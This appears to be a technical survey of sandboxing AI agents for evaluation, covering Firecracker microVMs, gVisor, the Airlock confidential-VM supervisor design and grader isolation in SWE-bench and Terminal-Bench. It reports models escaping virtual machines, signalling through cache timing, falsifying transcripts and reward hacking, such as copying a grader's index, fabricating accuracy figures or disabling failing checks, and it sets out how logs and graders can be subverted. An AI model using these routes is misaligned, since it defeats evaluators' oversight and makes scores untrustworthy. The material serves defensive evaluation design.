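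A network card or graphics processor can read and write memory without going through the page tables that control programs' access to it. Processors and their supporting chips therefore include a unit called the IOMMU, which limits each device to the memory the host has assigned to it. In the design that Agache and colleagues describe, Firecracker never gives a guest direct control of a physical device, so the guest's disk and network requests do not depend on the IOMMU. It becomes essential if an evaluator gives the virtual machine such control.

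### A small set of devices, and a restricted process

Firecracker replaces QEMU, the general-purpose program that many Linux systems use to provide a virtual machine's devices. QEMU can imitate more than 40 devices, including USB, video and sound hardware, and had over 1.4 million lines of code at the time of the paper. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines and provided only a disk, a network card, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. The keyboard code took fewer than 50 lines and the disk code around 1,400.

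Counting KVM makes the reduction in code 89% instead of 96%, because KVM adds about 120,000 lines to either system, bringing the totals to roughly 1.52 million and 170,000. Both systems also depend on the host's Linux kernel for scheduling, storage and networking. Agache and colleagues acknowledge that this gives Firecracker a larger trusted computing base, which they accepted in order to use mature components that their staff already knew how to operate.

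Firecracker omits some features for security. It doesn't let a guest open files in a shared folder, because the host would then have to run complex file-system code on the guest's requests. Instead, it gives the guest only a disk made of numbered blocks and leaves the file system to the guest's kernel. The developers also wrote Firecracker in Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors.

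A separate program called the jailer restricts the Firecracker process before the guest starts. It uses the same Linux features as a container: an almost empty root directory, separate namespaces, reduced privileges and a system-call filter. The filter permits 24 system calls, with limits on their arguments, and 30 device-control operations. The filter can be this strict because Firecracker does only a few things, whereas a container's filter has to allow the system calls needed by anything the agent might run.

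The jailer adds a second barrier behind Firecracker's device code, so an agent that took over the Firecracker process would still be in a tight sandbox. The two layers are only partly independent, because the jailer does not help against a serious flaw in KVM, which runs inside the host's kernel.

### Start time, memory and density

Agache and colleagues tested Firecracker version 0.20.0 on a server with 48 processor cores and 384 GB of memory. Software has changed since 2020, so their figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

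A microVM reached its application code in under 125 milliseconds, and one host could create up to 150 microVMs per second. When 50 preconfigured microVMs started at once, 99% were ready within 146 milliseconds. These results depended on a stripped-down guest kernel, because the standard Ubuntu kernel added about 900 milliseconds, partly because it searched for devices that Firecracker does not have.

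At the maximum rate, a host could create machines for 1,200 runs in eight seconds. An eighth of a second at the start is negligible for a run that lasts hours. Fast starts matter more in training, or when a grader needs a clean machine for every short test, because they remove the temptation to reuse an old one.

Lambda reuses a microVM for repeated calls to the same customer's function for up to 12 hours, and anything the function leaves in memory is still there at the next call. That suits a web service, but in an evaluation it would let one run leave material for the next. An evaluator who uses Firecracker therefore has to discard the microVM and its writable disk after each run.

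Firecracker's memory overhead was about 3 MB per virtual machine, compared with 131 MB for QEMU. This difference matters most for very small jobs. If each job gets 128 MB, a server with 384 GB can hold about 3,000 virtual machines under Firecracker and 1,500 under QEMU, ignoring the host's own memory needs. An agent that compiles software may need 4 GB, in which case the same server can hold 95 under Firecracker and 93 under QEMU. For such agents, Firecracker's small set of devices is a better reason to choose it than its memory use.

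In production, Lambda also promises its customers up to 10 times as much processor time and memory as its servers have, because most functions are idle at any moment. This works only when workloads are unrelated. Agache and colleagues point out that copies of the same application tend to get busy at the same time. A benchmark that launches a thousand attempts at similar tasks is close to that case, so agents packed as densely as Lambda's functions could slow one another down.

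Disk speed could also affect results. The test server's drives handled over 340,000 small reads per second, but a Firecracker guest got about 13,000, which the developers expected to improve. On a task with a time limit and heavy disk use, the same model could score lower in a microVM than in a container, so evaluators should check for this before comparing scores across the two.

### gVisor's substitute kernel

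gVisor, from Google, keeps the agent's programs away from the host's kernel without hardware virtualization. It is itself a kernel that runs as an ordinary program. When one of the agent's programs makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and carries out the work itself as far as it can. For the rest it calls the host, using a much smaller range of requests than the agent's programs could make directly.

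gVisor has a practical advantage on rented cloud machines because it can run without the processor's virtualization features. Firecracker needs those features, and a cloud provider may not make them available inside the virtual machines it rents out. AWS ran Firecracker on whole physical servers for Lambda. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) notes that gVisor's interception of system calls adds measurable overhead. gVisor also has to reproduce Linux's behaviour, so some programs may not work. A Firecracker microVM runs a real Linux kernel, and the only software AWS's engineers found that did not run in one needed specific hardware.

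| Environment | Kernel that the agent's programs call | What has to work correctly | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel | Every part of the host's kernel that the filter leaves open | A kernel flaw exposes the host |
| gVisor | A substitute kernel that runs as a program | gVisor, and the host's kernel for the calls gVisor makes | Slower system calls and some incompatible software |
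| Firecracker microVM | Its own Linux kernel | The processor, KVM, a few simulated devices and the host's kernel | Few devices, and none for graphics |
| QEMU virtual machine | Its own kernel, from a wide choice of operating systems | The processor, KVM, many more simulated devices and the host's kernel | Much more code exposed to the guest |

A microVM may not always expose less of the host's kernel than a substitute kernel does. Agache and colleagues cite a study in which virtual machines reached fewer of the host kernel's functions than ordinary programs did, but more than a design related to gVisor's did. The main argument for the microVM is that the processor enforces its memory boundary.

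### Sandboxes for agents in 2026

*Tracekit Box*, from October 2026, runs each agent job in its own Firecracker microVM, which has no network card. The microVM's only connection is a direct channel to a program on the host. That program starts commands in the microVM, passes on its network requests and collects the changed files at the end. A separate signing service on the host approves or refuses each connection and keeps a signed record. If the agent needs a password for an outside service, the microVM holds only a placeholder, and the host replaces it with the real password in requests to the approved destination.

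This design solves a problem from the previous section because it has no network card for an agent with administrator rights to reconfigure. But the program on the host now has to interpret whatever the agent sends, as simulated devices do. Ghosh tested the parts that do this with malformed input and found nine flaws, six of them in the network proxy, all of which he fixed. All 13 of his scripted end-to-end checks passed, but nobody had yet put a capable agent inside and instructed it to get out.

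The first version also runs Firecracker without the jailer, so it lacks the second barrier behind the device code. It limits which hosts an agent can contact but doesn't control what those hosts do next. As Ghosh warns, an agent can therefore still reach other hosts indirectly, through any approved host that fetches pages or packages on request.

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) presents a microVM sandbox for programmers who run coding agents on Apple computers. It uses Apple's virtualization framework instead of Firecracker. Prasakis first surveyed 80 people. Of the 68 who used coding agents, only 26 ran them in a sandbox at the time. The sample was small and leaned towards security professionals, so he expects the real share to be lower. Current and former sandbox users complained most about networking, setting up their tools again and sharing files.

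SideKernel therefore gives up some isolation for convenience. It automatically gives the agent read and write access to the folder where the user starts it, lets the host reach services inside the sandbox, and allows internet access unless the user turns it off. This may be a reasonable tradeoff for a programmer who wants the agent to edit that folder. But if an evaluator started SideKernel from a folder containing the hidden tests, the agent could read them even with the virtual machine working as designed. Prasakis also states that SideKernel has had no formal security review.

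Inspect, UK AISI's open-source evaluation framework, lets the evaluator choose the isolation for each test. The built-in "local" option runs the agent's commands in the same file system as the evaluation, and UK AISI advises using it only if the whole evaluation is already inside another sandbox. The other built-in option is a Docker container. UK AISI's August 2025 toolkit supports groups of Docker containers, larger container systems managed by Kubernetes, and full virtual machines managed by Proxmox, which UK AISI recommends for high-risk evaluations. UK AISI also offers a version that uses virtual machines in Amazon's cloud.

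AISI's guidance treats isolation as three separate choices: which tools the agent gets, how well the host is protected, and what the agent can reach over the network. This is more useful than ranking sandboxes from weak to strong, because replacing a container with a virtual machine protects the host better but doesn't change the agent's tools or network access.

### Where the boundary can still fail

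The code that runs a virtual machine can have flaws, and agents are getting better at finding them. In August, Trail of Bits warned in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is no longer enough to contain an agent with advanced hacking skills, although the agent in its informal test did not escape from Firecracker.

The evidence for Firecracker's security is encouraging but indirect. It has protected Lambda since 2018 and was handling trillions of requests a month by 2020. Most of those requests came from customers who wanted their programs to work, so this record is much stronger evidence of reliability than of resistance to attack. Agache and colleagues could set numerical targets for memory and speed but found that isolation stayed "stubbornly qualitative". Their measurements don't give a probability of escape that an evaluator could use in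 a risk calculation.

Much of the work of maintaining isolation is keeping the software that enforces it up to date. AWS updates its Lambda servers by replacing each server's whole software image rather than patching individual programs, then checks that the new version has reached every machine. An evaluator could do the same between batches of runs, which would also remove anything an agent had left on the host.

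An agent that has to train or modify a model usually needs a graphics processor, but *Tracekit Box* doesn't support them, and Firecracker, as its developers described it, lacks the connection they use. Another hypervisor can give a virtual machine direct control of a graphics processor, with the IOMMU confining the device to that machine's memory. The agent can then send commands to complex hardware and built-in software that the hypervisor doesn't inspect. The evaluator also has to make sure that no data stays in the device's memory for the next run. Placing the graphics processor behind a network service on another machine avoids direct access, but that service needs its own limits.

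Virtual machines on the same server also share its hardware, so one may be able to infer something about another from small differences in timing, for example in a shared processor cache. These side channels can leak secrets even when every page table is correct. Agache and colleagues say that no single layer can stop them all. They recommend turning off the feature that lets two programs run on one processor core at once, not merging identical memory pages from different guests, and avoiding shared files. Some of these measures reduce performance or the number of virtual machines a server can hold. Firecracker does not protect against leaks through power use or temperature.

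An evaluator can avoid much of this risk by choosing what shares a physical server. If the answer key is on a different server from the agent, the agent cannot read it through a shared cache. Runs that must not communicate can also go on separate servers, though this gives up some of the density that made microVMs attractive.

A microVM also doesn't protect the agent's machine from its host, so whoever controls the host can read the machine's memory and change its disk. Confidential virtual machines address this problem by using the processor to protect that memory even from the host.

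The Coalition for Secure AI found that in most of the 2026 cases it lists, the agent used network access that someone had given it, on purpose or by mistake, rather than escaping a sandbox. The list includes only known cases, and a successful escape might be harder to notice. Still, it suggests that an evaluator with an open network and ordinary containers should usually secure the network before the containers.

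### What an evaluator gains

Firecracker's clearest benefit is that an agent can have administrator rights without direct access to the host's kernel. The agent can install software, change system settings and even crash its own kernel, and the damage stays in one microVM unless the agent also escapes KVM or Firecracker. Evaluators no longer have to remove tools from a task to make the sandbox safer, so they can measure more of what a model can do. If each run has its own microVM, an agent that takes over its kernel still has no direct access to other runs' processes or files.

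None of this protects a score from what is already inside the microVM. An agent can read a reference solution the evaluator left on the virtual disk, or download one if the network allows it. UT Austin gives the example of a student's submission that rewrites the test file so that every test passes. An agent can do the same in a microVM if it can change the tests. Even if the evaluator adds the tests after the agent has finished, they will run on a system where the agent may have had administrator rights for hours.

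## Airlock: protecting the supervisor from a compromised host

Evaluators often run the software that controls which files and network addresses an agent can use on the same host as the agent's virtual machine, and keep the log of the agent's actions there too. An agent that escapes to the host and gains administrator rights can change the rules and edit the log. OpenAI has confirmed that capable models can find such escapes. For *Securing our frontier model training environment* (23 October 2026), OpenAI had its strongest models attack its own containment. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the models found flaws that let them out of the virtual machines. OpenAI has since disclosed and fixed vulnerabilities in several of those virtual machines.

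In November, *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to keep the rules and the log intact even if the host is compromised. The researchers work at Imperial College London and Microsoft. Their design relies on confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects from the host. Intel's version is called TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP, and Arm's is CCA.

### Memory the host cannot read

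*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD stops the hypervisor from reading a guest's memory. A small security processor on the chip creates an encryption key for each virtual machine and never gives it to the hypervisor. The memory controller encrypts the guest's data as it leaves the chip and decrypts it when the guest reads it back, so a hypervisor that copies the guest's memory gets only encrypted data. When the guest stops running, the hardware also encrypts the contents of its registers.

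Encryption alone would still let the hypervisor swap two encrypted pages or put back an old one. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table of memory assignments, and the processor checks relevant memory accesses against it. If the hypervisor has moved or replaced a page, the access fails and the guest can detect the change. Arm CCA instead uses trusted firmware, called the Realm Management Monitor, to maintain the page tables that an ordinary hypervisor would control, and the host must request changes from it.

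The host still decides when the guest runs and how much memory it gets, and can pause the guest or shut it down. It can see when the guest stops to request something and how long the request takes. It also normally operates the virtual disk and network card, so the guest has to place outgoing data in memory that the host can read. Software inside the guest must encrypt that data if it is sensitive.

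Cryptographic methods can protect data during computation without special hardware, but Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, put their cost at two to four orders of magnitude. That makes them impractical for large interactive models. (Kogias and Haddadi also worked on Airlock.)

### How remote attestation works

A compromised host could start an ordinary virtual machine and claim that it was confidential. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere, the verifier, check the claim before sending it any secrets. On AMD's hardware it works like this:

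1. As the host loads the guest, the security processor computes a running hash of its initial memory. For each page, the new value is SHA-384(previous value, hash of the page's contents, address, page type, permissions). The final value is called the measurement. A change to a single byte, or to the order of the pages, produces a different measurement.
2. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before. The guest creates a key pair for an encrypted connection and puts a hash of the random number and its public key into a 64-byte field of its request for a report.
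3. The security processor writes a report with the measurement, that field, the firmware versions and the security settings. It signs the report with a key derived from secrets built into the chip and from the firmware version.
4. The verifier checks the signature and follows the certificates back to AMD's root key, of which it should keep its own copy. It also checks that AMD has not revoked them.
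5. The verifier compares the measurement with the one it expects, checks the random number and the connection key, and rejects outdated firmware or a guest in debug mode. If everything matches, it can release the secrets.

The connection key matters because a genuine report could describe one machine while the verifier was talking to another. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) therefore treats the connection's identity as something to prove separately. On Intel TDX, separate protected programs from Intel help sign the report, as *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes. On Arm CCA, the Realm Management Monitor produces the report.

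The verifier also has to know the correct measurement in advance. Asad and colleagues point out that this requires byte-for-byte identical builds, so even a timestamp inside a program can make the comparison fail.

A valid report shows that genuine hardware with a particular firmware version started a virtual machine from a particular set of bytes. It doesn't show that the software is safe, or that nobody has taken it over since. In a typical setup, the measurement covers the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's settings and a small initial file system, but not anything the guest loads later from a disk or the network.

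This is a serious limitation for an agent's own machine, because an agent with administrator rights may replace most of the software within an hour without changing the measurement. Attestation is much more informative about a machine that runs fixed software and that the agent doesn't control.

### Why Airlock uses two machines

The supervisor is the program that checks the agent's requests against a policy, holds its passwords and logs its activity. Abdollahi and colleagues compare three places to put the supervisor.

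| Layout | If the agent takes over its own kernel | If an attacker takes over the host |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and agent separated by host software | The supervisor is safe while the host's isolation holds | The attacker controls the policy and the log |
| Supervisor and agent in one confidential virtual machine | The agent can attack the supervisor from the kernel they share | The attacker cannot read or change either one's memory |
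| Supervisor and agent in two confidential virtual machines | The supervisor has its own kernel and protected memory | The attacker cannot read or change either one's memory |

The second layout suits a company that trusts its agent but not its cloud provider. In an evaluation, the agent is the main potential threat, so putting the supervisor beside it would leave the supervisor exposed to it. Airlock uses the third layout, which runs the agent in one virtual machine (the agent VM) and the supervisor in another (the Airlock VM).

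*SoK* (2025) notes that SEV-SNP lets the owner of a confidential machine divide it into four privilege levels. The Airlock researchers suggest a related arrangement as a possible way to bring their design to AMD and Intel hardware. They built their two-machine version on Arm CCA because they could modify its firmware. Building that version directly on AMD and Intel hardware would require both companies' cooperation.

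### Following a request to the outside

Airlock builds on OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running and controlling agents. When an agent tries to fetch a web page, a small program beside it, called the broker, intercepts the attempt and passes it to the supervisor in the Airlock VM. The supervisor checks the destination and type of request against the network policy. If the policy allows the connection, a logging program records it, and the Airlock VM opens it through its own network card and relays the data. As in Tracekit Box, the agent holds only placeholder passwords, and the supervisor fills in the real ones.

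An agent that takes over the kernel of its VM can bypass the broker. But the agent VM has no network card it can use independently, so the agent still has to send its requests to the Airlock VM. The supervisor treats all these requests as untrusted. It also opens the connection to the broker itself and doesn't accept connections that start in the agent VM.

The agent VM has no disk of its own. Its entire file system is a folder that the Airlock VM provides. When a program opens a file, the agent VM's kernel sends a request to a file server in the Airlock VM. A policy engine there checks the path against a list of permitted locations, and the server refuses any link that leads out of the folder. Once the file is open, the agent VM's kernel can cache what it reads and delay its writes, which avoids many requests to the file server.

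Each file request also states which user made it, and the policy engine applies that user's rules. The agent VM's kernel supplies the user's identity, so an agent that controls the kernel could presumably pretend to be any user. An evaluator should assume that such an agent has the widest access the policy gives to any user, and keep anything secret out of the shared folder.

### Shared memory and signals

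Virtual machines normally exchange data and signals through the host, so a compromised host could read or change them. Airlock instead sets up a direct channel between the VMs when they start. Each VM gives the Realm Management Monitor firmware a policy that identifies the other VM by its initial measurement. The firmware checks that the two policies agree and match the running VMs. It then opens a region of memory to those two VMs alone, removes any memory the agent VM was sharing with the host, and blocks further sharing. Neither VM can change its policy afterwards, and the Airlock VM's attestation report includes the accepted policy. A verifier can therefore check both the supervisor's software and whether the agent is confined behind it.

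After one VM writes a request into the shared memory, it has to alert the other. Airlock adds a firmware call for this. The firmware reserves one of the slots that processors use to deliver interrupts to VMs, hides it from the host, and rejects the host's attempts to use it. The host therefore can't forge a signal, but it can delay one because it still controls when each VM runs. With the interrupt controller on the researchers' test board, the host could also detect that a signal was on its way. Hiding this completely requires a newer controller, GICv5.

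### A log that outlives the supervisor

The log also has to survive a takeover of the Airlock VM. The logging program links each record to the previous one with a hash and sends the records in batches to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones. An attacker who later takes over the VM could add false entries but could not rewrite those already in the ledger.

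A new encrypted web connection waits until the service has confirmed the connection's record. File accesses don't wait. Their records go out every two seconds by default, so a takeover could destroy the last few seconds of records. When nothing happens, the log sends a signal every ten seconds, which lets a verifier distinguish an idle agent from a log that someone has stopped.

The log records connections and file operations. It doesn't record every command the agent runs or what the command returns, so Airlock would not have prevented the false transcripts that METR found at OpenAI. The agent's software, including the part that communicates with the model, runs in the agent VM. To get a transcript the agent can't falsify, an evaluator would have to move that software out of the VM or keep a separate record of the model's requests.

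### The prototype and its costs

Abdollahi and colleagues wrote that no commercial processor with Arm CCA was available to them, although they named Nvidia's Vera and Microsoft's Cobalt as platforms for the design. They checked that Airlock's functions worked on QEMU, which imitated the missing hardware in software. They measured Airlock's speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a small development board whose processor lacks CCA, with modified software imitating the separation between the host and the confidential machines.

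The design's central hardware protection was therefore never in operation. The paper also reports no attack tests. Its security analysis is a reasoned argument about what an attacker could reach, and nobody appears to have put a capable agent in the agent VM and told it to break out.

The speed tests compared Airlock with the same software inside a single confidential machine. They used the OpenClaw agent with GPT-6.1 Sol on 12 tasks, and each task ran six times per setup.

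| Measurement | One confidential machine | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip for a 64-byte message | 35.3 microseconds | 30.9 microseconds |
| Round trip for a 256 KB message | 171.8 microseconds | 374.5 microseconds |
| Local processing per task | 15.5 seconds | 20.7 seconds |
| Total time per task | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds |
| Total time per task, with the external log | Not measured | 95.0 seconds |

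Short messages were fast because the firmware delivers signals directly. A signal and its reply took 9.9 microseconds, compared with 38.5 when the host passed them on. Throughput for large transfers between the machines fell by 51–70%. Most file operations slowed by no more than 14%, but a test that forced every small write onto the disk before continuing took 2.5 times as long per write.

Airlock increased local processing time by a third, but tasks took only 7% longer overall because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. The external log added another 4%. These totals are noisy because the number of steps varied between runs, and the disk-heavy tasks even finished 4% sooner under Airlock. Airlock added about 0.43 seconds of local processing per step, which would be about 14 minutes over a run of 1,900 steps. The researchers did not check whether the agent's answers were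 correct.

The comparison measures the overhead of moving the supervisor to a second machine, but not the overhead of confidential computing, because both setups used the same imitation of it. Encrypting the disk and detecting old copies of its data had a much larger effect, reducing large reads from 112 to 14 MB per second. The researchers attribute this drop to the board's lack of encryption hardware.

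Airlock also needs a second virtual machine for every agent. This VM had 1 GB of memory in the tests, and at that size 1,200 agents would need 1.2 TB for their supervisors alone. The researchers did not test how small the Airlock VM could be, but an evaluator couldn't pack these machines as densely as Firecracker's microVMs. The agent VM in the prototype also has no graphics processor.

### What remains exposed

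Airlock protects the supervisor from the host, but it does not confine an agent that has reached the host. Such an agent could use any of the host's network connections without asking the supervisor, so the evaluator still needs a firewall outside the machine. Airlock guarantees only that the agent can't obtain the passwords in the Airlock VM and that earlier log entries survive.

Escaping to the host should at least be harder. The agent VM doesn't use the host's disk or network devices, so the agent can't attack the code that runs them. A small connection remains because the host still handles the agent VM's device configuration lookups.

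The Airlock VM becomes the more obvious target. It runs its own Linux kernel, the OpenShell supervisor and a file server, and all three must handle the agent's requests correctly. The researchers' changes to the firmware and the programs in the Airlock VM come to about 9,500 lines. By default, the Airlock VM's kernel processes incoming network messages because this is faster. A flaw in that code could give the agent control of the whole Airlock VM at once, whereas Firecracker runs its device code in a restricted process.

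Even a perfect supervisor enforces only the policy it is given. If the policy had allowed OpenAI's package service in July, Airlock would have approved the agents' connections to it. The log would have recorded those connections, but not which systems the service contacted next.

Firmware is part of the trusted computing base on all three platforms, and a flaw there can undermine memory protection and attestation. Airlock increases that risk slightly by adding 629 lines to the Realm Management Monitor. Asad and colleagues cite researchers who used software alone to extract a root secret from an earlier generation of AMD processors. With it, they could forge attestation reports for any firmware version on the affected chips. A patch has fixed the initial weakness, but an agent that controls a host might look for a similar one.

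Software can also exploit side channels. Engadget reports that in OpenAI's October tests, agents communicated by changing the contents of a processor's cache and timing how long data took to load. Encrypting memory doesn't prevent this, so agents that must not communicate still need separate servers.

A compromised host can also stop the Airlock VM. The agent VM then loses its files and its network connection, so the agent gains no new access this way. But the evaluation fails, and someone has to notice that the log has stopped receiving entries.

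Researchers have defeated confidential computing with physical attacks, either by attaching equipment to the wires between a processor and its memory or by disturbing the chip's voltage. An agent confined to software can't carry out these attacks directly because they require physical access to the running machine. It would have to persuade or pay someone who has that access. Physical attacks matter more to an outside evaluator who relies on attestation from a machine in a developer's data centre, where the developer's staff can open the case.

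## SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench: grading where the agent's code runs

Airlock's supervisor treats everything the agent sends as untrusted data and never has to run it. A grader, the component that decides whether an agent's work passes, usually can't avoid running the agent's code, because testing a program the agent wrote or repaired normally requires running it.

In one task from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs, the agent must extend a small scripting language so that `"abcdef"[::2]`, which selects every second letter, returns "ace". Many different programs would do this correctly. A grader can accept them all if it runs the code and checks the answer, but it would reject most of them if it compared the code with a reference solution.

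The agent's code runs during grading, after the agent itself has stopped. In a typical Python test, the test program loads the submitted code into its own process, calls it, compares the result with the expected one and writes a report. The harness takes the score from that report. Because the submitted code runs in the same process, it can access everything the test program can, including the files the test reads, the tools it uses and the report it writes. Even opening a submitted file can give the agent's code this access, because some file formats can contain instructions that run when the file loads. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) found this to be a recurring pattern in the agent runs they studied.

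### Six kinds of failure

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) sorts the known attacks on graders into six classes, and an attack can belong to several.

Answers are disclosed when an agent obtains the expected outputs, the hidden tests or a reference solution. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to find certain identifiers in a 50 MB log. OpenAI's o3 looked through the task folder, found an index meant only for the grader, and copied the identifiers from it. This took two tool calls instead of about eight.

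An agent can forge a result when the grader accepts a report of success without checking it. Another of Thaman's tasks required a trained model and its accuracy figures. The task's checker only confirmed that the figures were numbers and that a model file existed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made up plausible figures and submitted them with an empty model file.

Agents can also alter the checks by changing the tests, the scoring code or the tools these depend on. Houlamy and colleagues cite an agent that disabled a failing check in the code it was supposed to fix.

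Test cases interfere when one leaves behind something that changes the result of the next. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must write a single file that works as both a Python program and a C program. The tests run the file as Python and then as C in the same environment, so the Python run can tamper with the C run. Houlamy and colleagues found that a submission could pass even if it printed nothing when run as C.

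Malicious output can harm the component that reads it. Houlamy and colleagues found that a grader in their own work set how much memory to reserve from a number reported by the agent's program, so an enormous number could have exhausted the host's memory.

The last class is misuse of permitted access. An agent allowed to install packages can fix a bug by installing a newer version of the software that already contains the maintainers' fix, instead of repairing the code itself. OpenAI's agents misused their package service on a much larger scale.

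### Five places to run the tests

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 command-line tasks. When the agent finishes, the harness runs the tests in the agent's container. This is convenient when the task is to configure a machine, because the tests run on the machine exactly as the agent left it. But they also depend on whatever programs, libraries and background processes the agent left there. SWE-Lancer, another programming benchmark, reuses the agent's machine in the same way. In Inspect, the scorer runs outside the sandbox, but if it needs to run the agent's code, it typically does so in the sandbox where the agent worked.

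METR's Task Standard, a format for writing agent tasks, also scores in the agent's container but uses separate Unix user accounts for the agent and for scoring. The agent's account can't open files that belong to the scoring account, provided the task's author has set the permissions correctly and the kernel enforces them. This works poorly for tasks in which the agent needs administrator rights, because an administrator can override file permissions.

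SWE-bench gives agents real bug reports from open-source projects and asks for a patch, a file that lists changes to the code. Its harness applies the patch in a fresh container, so background processes and altered system tools from the agent's session don't carry over. The patch can still affect the tests. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, found that the harness restores the original test files but keeps other files that the patch adds, some of which the test framework loads automatically. The harness then determines the result from the test log. According to Houlamy and colleagues, the harness's developers acknowledge in a code comment that a patch can print passing lines to this log, and the harness catches this only if the test command also ends with an error.

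Harbor, the framework that now runs Terminal-Bench, has offered a separate verifier since May 2026. The task's author lists the files to copy from the agent's sandbox to a second sandbox, which has its own software (Harbor, 2026). A short list keeps out most of what an agent could have changed. However, the tests can check only the copied files, not the full state of the machine, so tasks about a running service are harder to convert. DeepSWE uses the separate verifier but applies the agent's whole patch there before testing, which leaves much the same gap as in SWE-bench.

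In October 2026, Harbor added the Rewardkit Worker after an audit of Terminal-Bench's graders. The Worker runs the submitted program in the verifier's container under an account with few rights, while the grader keeps the expected answers under another account. The submitted program should no longer be able to report its own result. However, the answers are in the same container, so a kernel flaw or a wrong file permission could expose them. Each task's author decides whether and how to use the Worker. According to its design document, a grader can still pass bad work if it relies on the exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. Test cases share one container, and the Worker limits only running time and output size.

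| Arrangement | Example | What has to be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| One shared container | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Everything the agent left in the container |
| Separate user accounts | METR Task Standard | The kernel and the permissions set for each task |
| Fresh container | SWE-bench | The submitted patch while the tests run, and the test log |
| Separate verifier | Harbor, as used by DeepSWE | The list of copied files, and the submitted code while it runs |
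| Unprivileged worker beside the answers | Harbor's Rewardkit Worker | The kernel, the container's software, the file permissions and each author's grading code |

Some of these examples are out of date. Terminal-Bench 2.0 came out with Harbor in November 2025 (Terminal-Bench, 2025), and the benchmark's current run instructions specify version 4.1.0. Houlamy and colleagues report that Terminal-Bench has begun to adopt the Worker. Results for the shared container are therefore relevant to published 2.0 scores but may not apply to newer ones. Harbor's *Core Concepts* also describes a setting for the account the agent runs under, so an author can combine separate accounts with either of Harbor's other arrangements.

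### BenchJack's audit

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark instead of solving its tasks. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and scores submissions. It then searches the code for eight kinds of flaw, and finally builds an attack and tests it through the benchmark's official entry point. The attack may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation.

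BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten well-known benchmarks. Its attacks earned near-perfect scores on nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, where the attack worked on less than 90% of the tasks. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The high scores came mainly from flaws that affected every task, particularly agents and graders sharing an environment and graders trusting output the agent could influence.

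These scores show what a determined attacker could get, not how much cheating has inflated published results. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran a separate audit in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They told three leading models to cheat on Terminal-Bench 2.0 but hid the test code from them. This produced confirmed exploits for 47 of the 89 tasks (53%). The gap between that figure and BenchJack's near-perfect score suggests that an attacker gains a lot from reading the grading code. For a public benchmark, that code may be in a model's training data.

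Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent patch each benchmark. The patches blocked nearly all of the original attacks, but BenchJack found new ones when it ran again. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable, and the share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro). Up to three rounds of patching brought that share below 10% on those four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, though BenchJack may have missed some hacks. The researchers picked these four because the first patch had worked on them, so the result is weak evidence about the other benchmarks.

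The researchers' checklist for benchmark designers has 30 questions, and its section on isolation makes six recommendations:

- Run the evaluation code outside the agent's container or virtual machine.
- Keep reference answers and grading criteria out of the agent's file system.
- Make the tests and scoring scripts read-only.
- Copy the agent's files out of its environment before inspecting them.
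- Check that the evaluation scripts are unchanged before running them.
- If the agent and the evaluator have to share an environment, separate them with operating-system permissions.

This is a sound minimum, but the first item covers only the environment where the agent worked. A grader that runs the submitted code in a fresh container satisfies it, even though the agent's code then runs beside the tests. Another item on the checklist, which takes almost no effort, is to run an agent that submits empty answers and treat any task that gives it points as broken.

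### What a separate verifier removes

Zheng and colleagues studied which kinds of isolation would have stopped real exploits. They selected 456 runs for close study from more than 31,000 public agent runs on three benchmarks. Human reviewers found reward hacking, meaning a route to a passing score that the task's author did not intend, in 314 of the 456 (69%). This percentage isn't an estimate of how often agents cheat, because the researchers chose which runs to study and some contained deliberately elicited exploits.

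They then used seven properties to describe the path from the agent's work to its score. A formal model covers the first six in the table, and they used a program to search the model's possible states for violations. Finally, they worked out which of the 419 separate exploits in their collection each of six protections would have made impossible.

| Property | What it requires | Effect of a separate verifier |
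|---|---|---|
| Observation | Hidden material stays hidden from the agent | Removes 82–95% of exposed tasks |
| Authority | The agent can't change what the grader relies on | Removes 82–95% |
| Handoff | Only declared files reach the grader | Removes 82–95% |
| Reward source | The score comes from the trusted grader | Removes 82–95% |
| Failure handling | Crashes, timeouts and malformed answers count as failures | None |
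| Release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftovers don't help later attempts | Some; no other protection had any |
| Meaning | A passing result means what the benchmark intends | None |

No other protection did as much. Running the agent under an unprivileged account removed about half of the exposures in observation and authority. Making the task's files read-only removed a third of those in authority. Hiding the grader's files until the agent had finished had most of the separate verifier's effect on observation, which suggests that most leaks came from files left within the agent's reach. Blocking the network and restricting system calls each removed only 2%, because nearly all the exploits in this collection were local, so that figure doesn't show how much either protection would help in an evaluation like OpenAI's.

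None of the six protections improved failure handling or meaning, because both depend on how the grader interprets a result. For example, Wang and colleagues found that if the scoring function crashed in MLE-bench, a benchmark for machine-learning work, the harness recorded a missing score and did not count the run as a failure. Moving that function to another machine would not have changed this.

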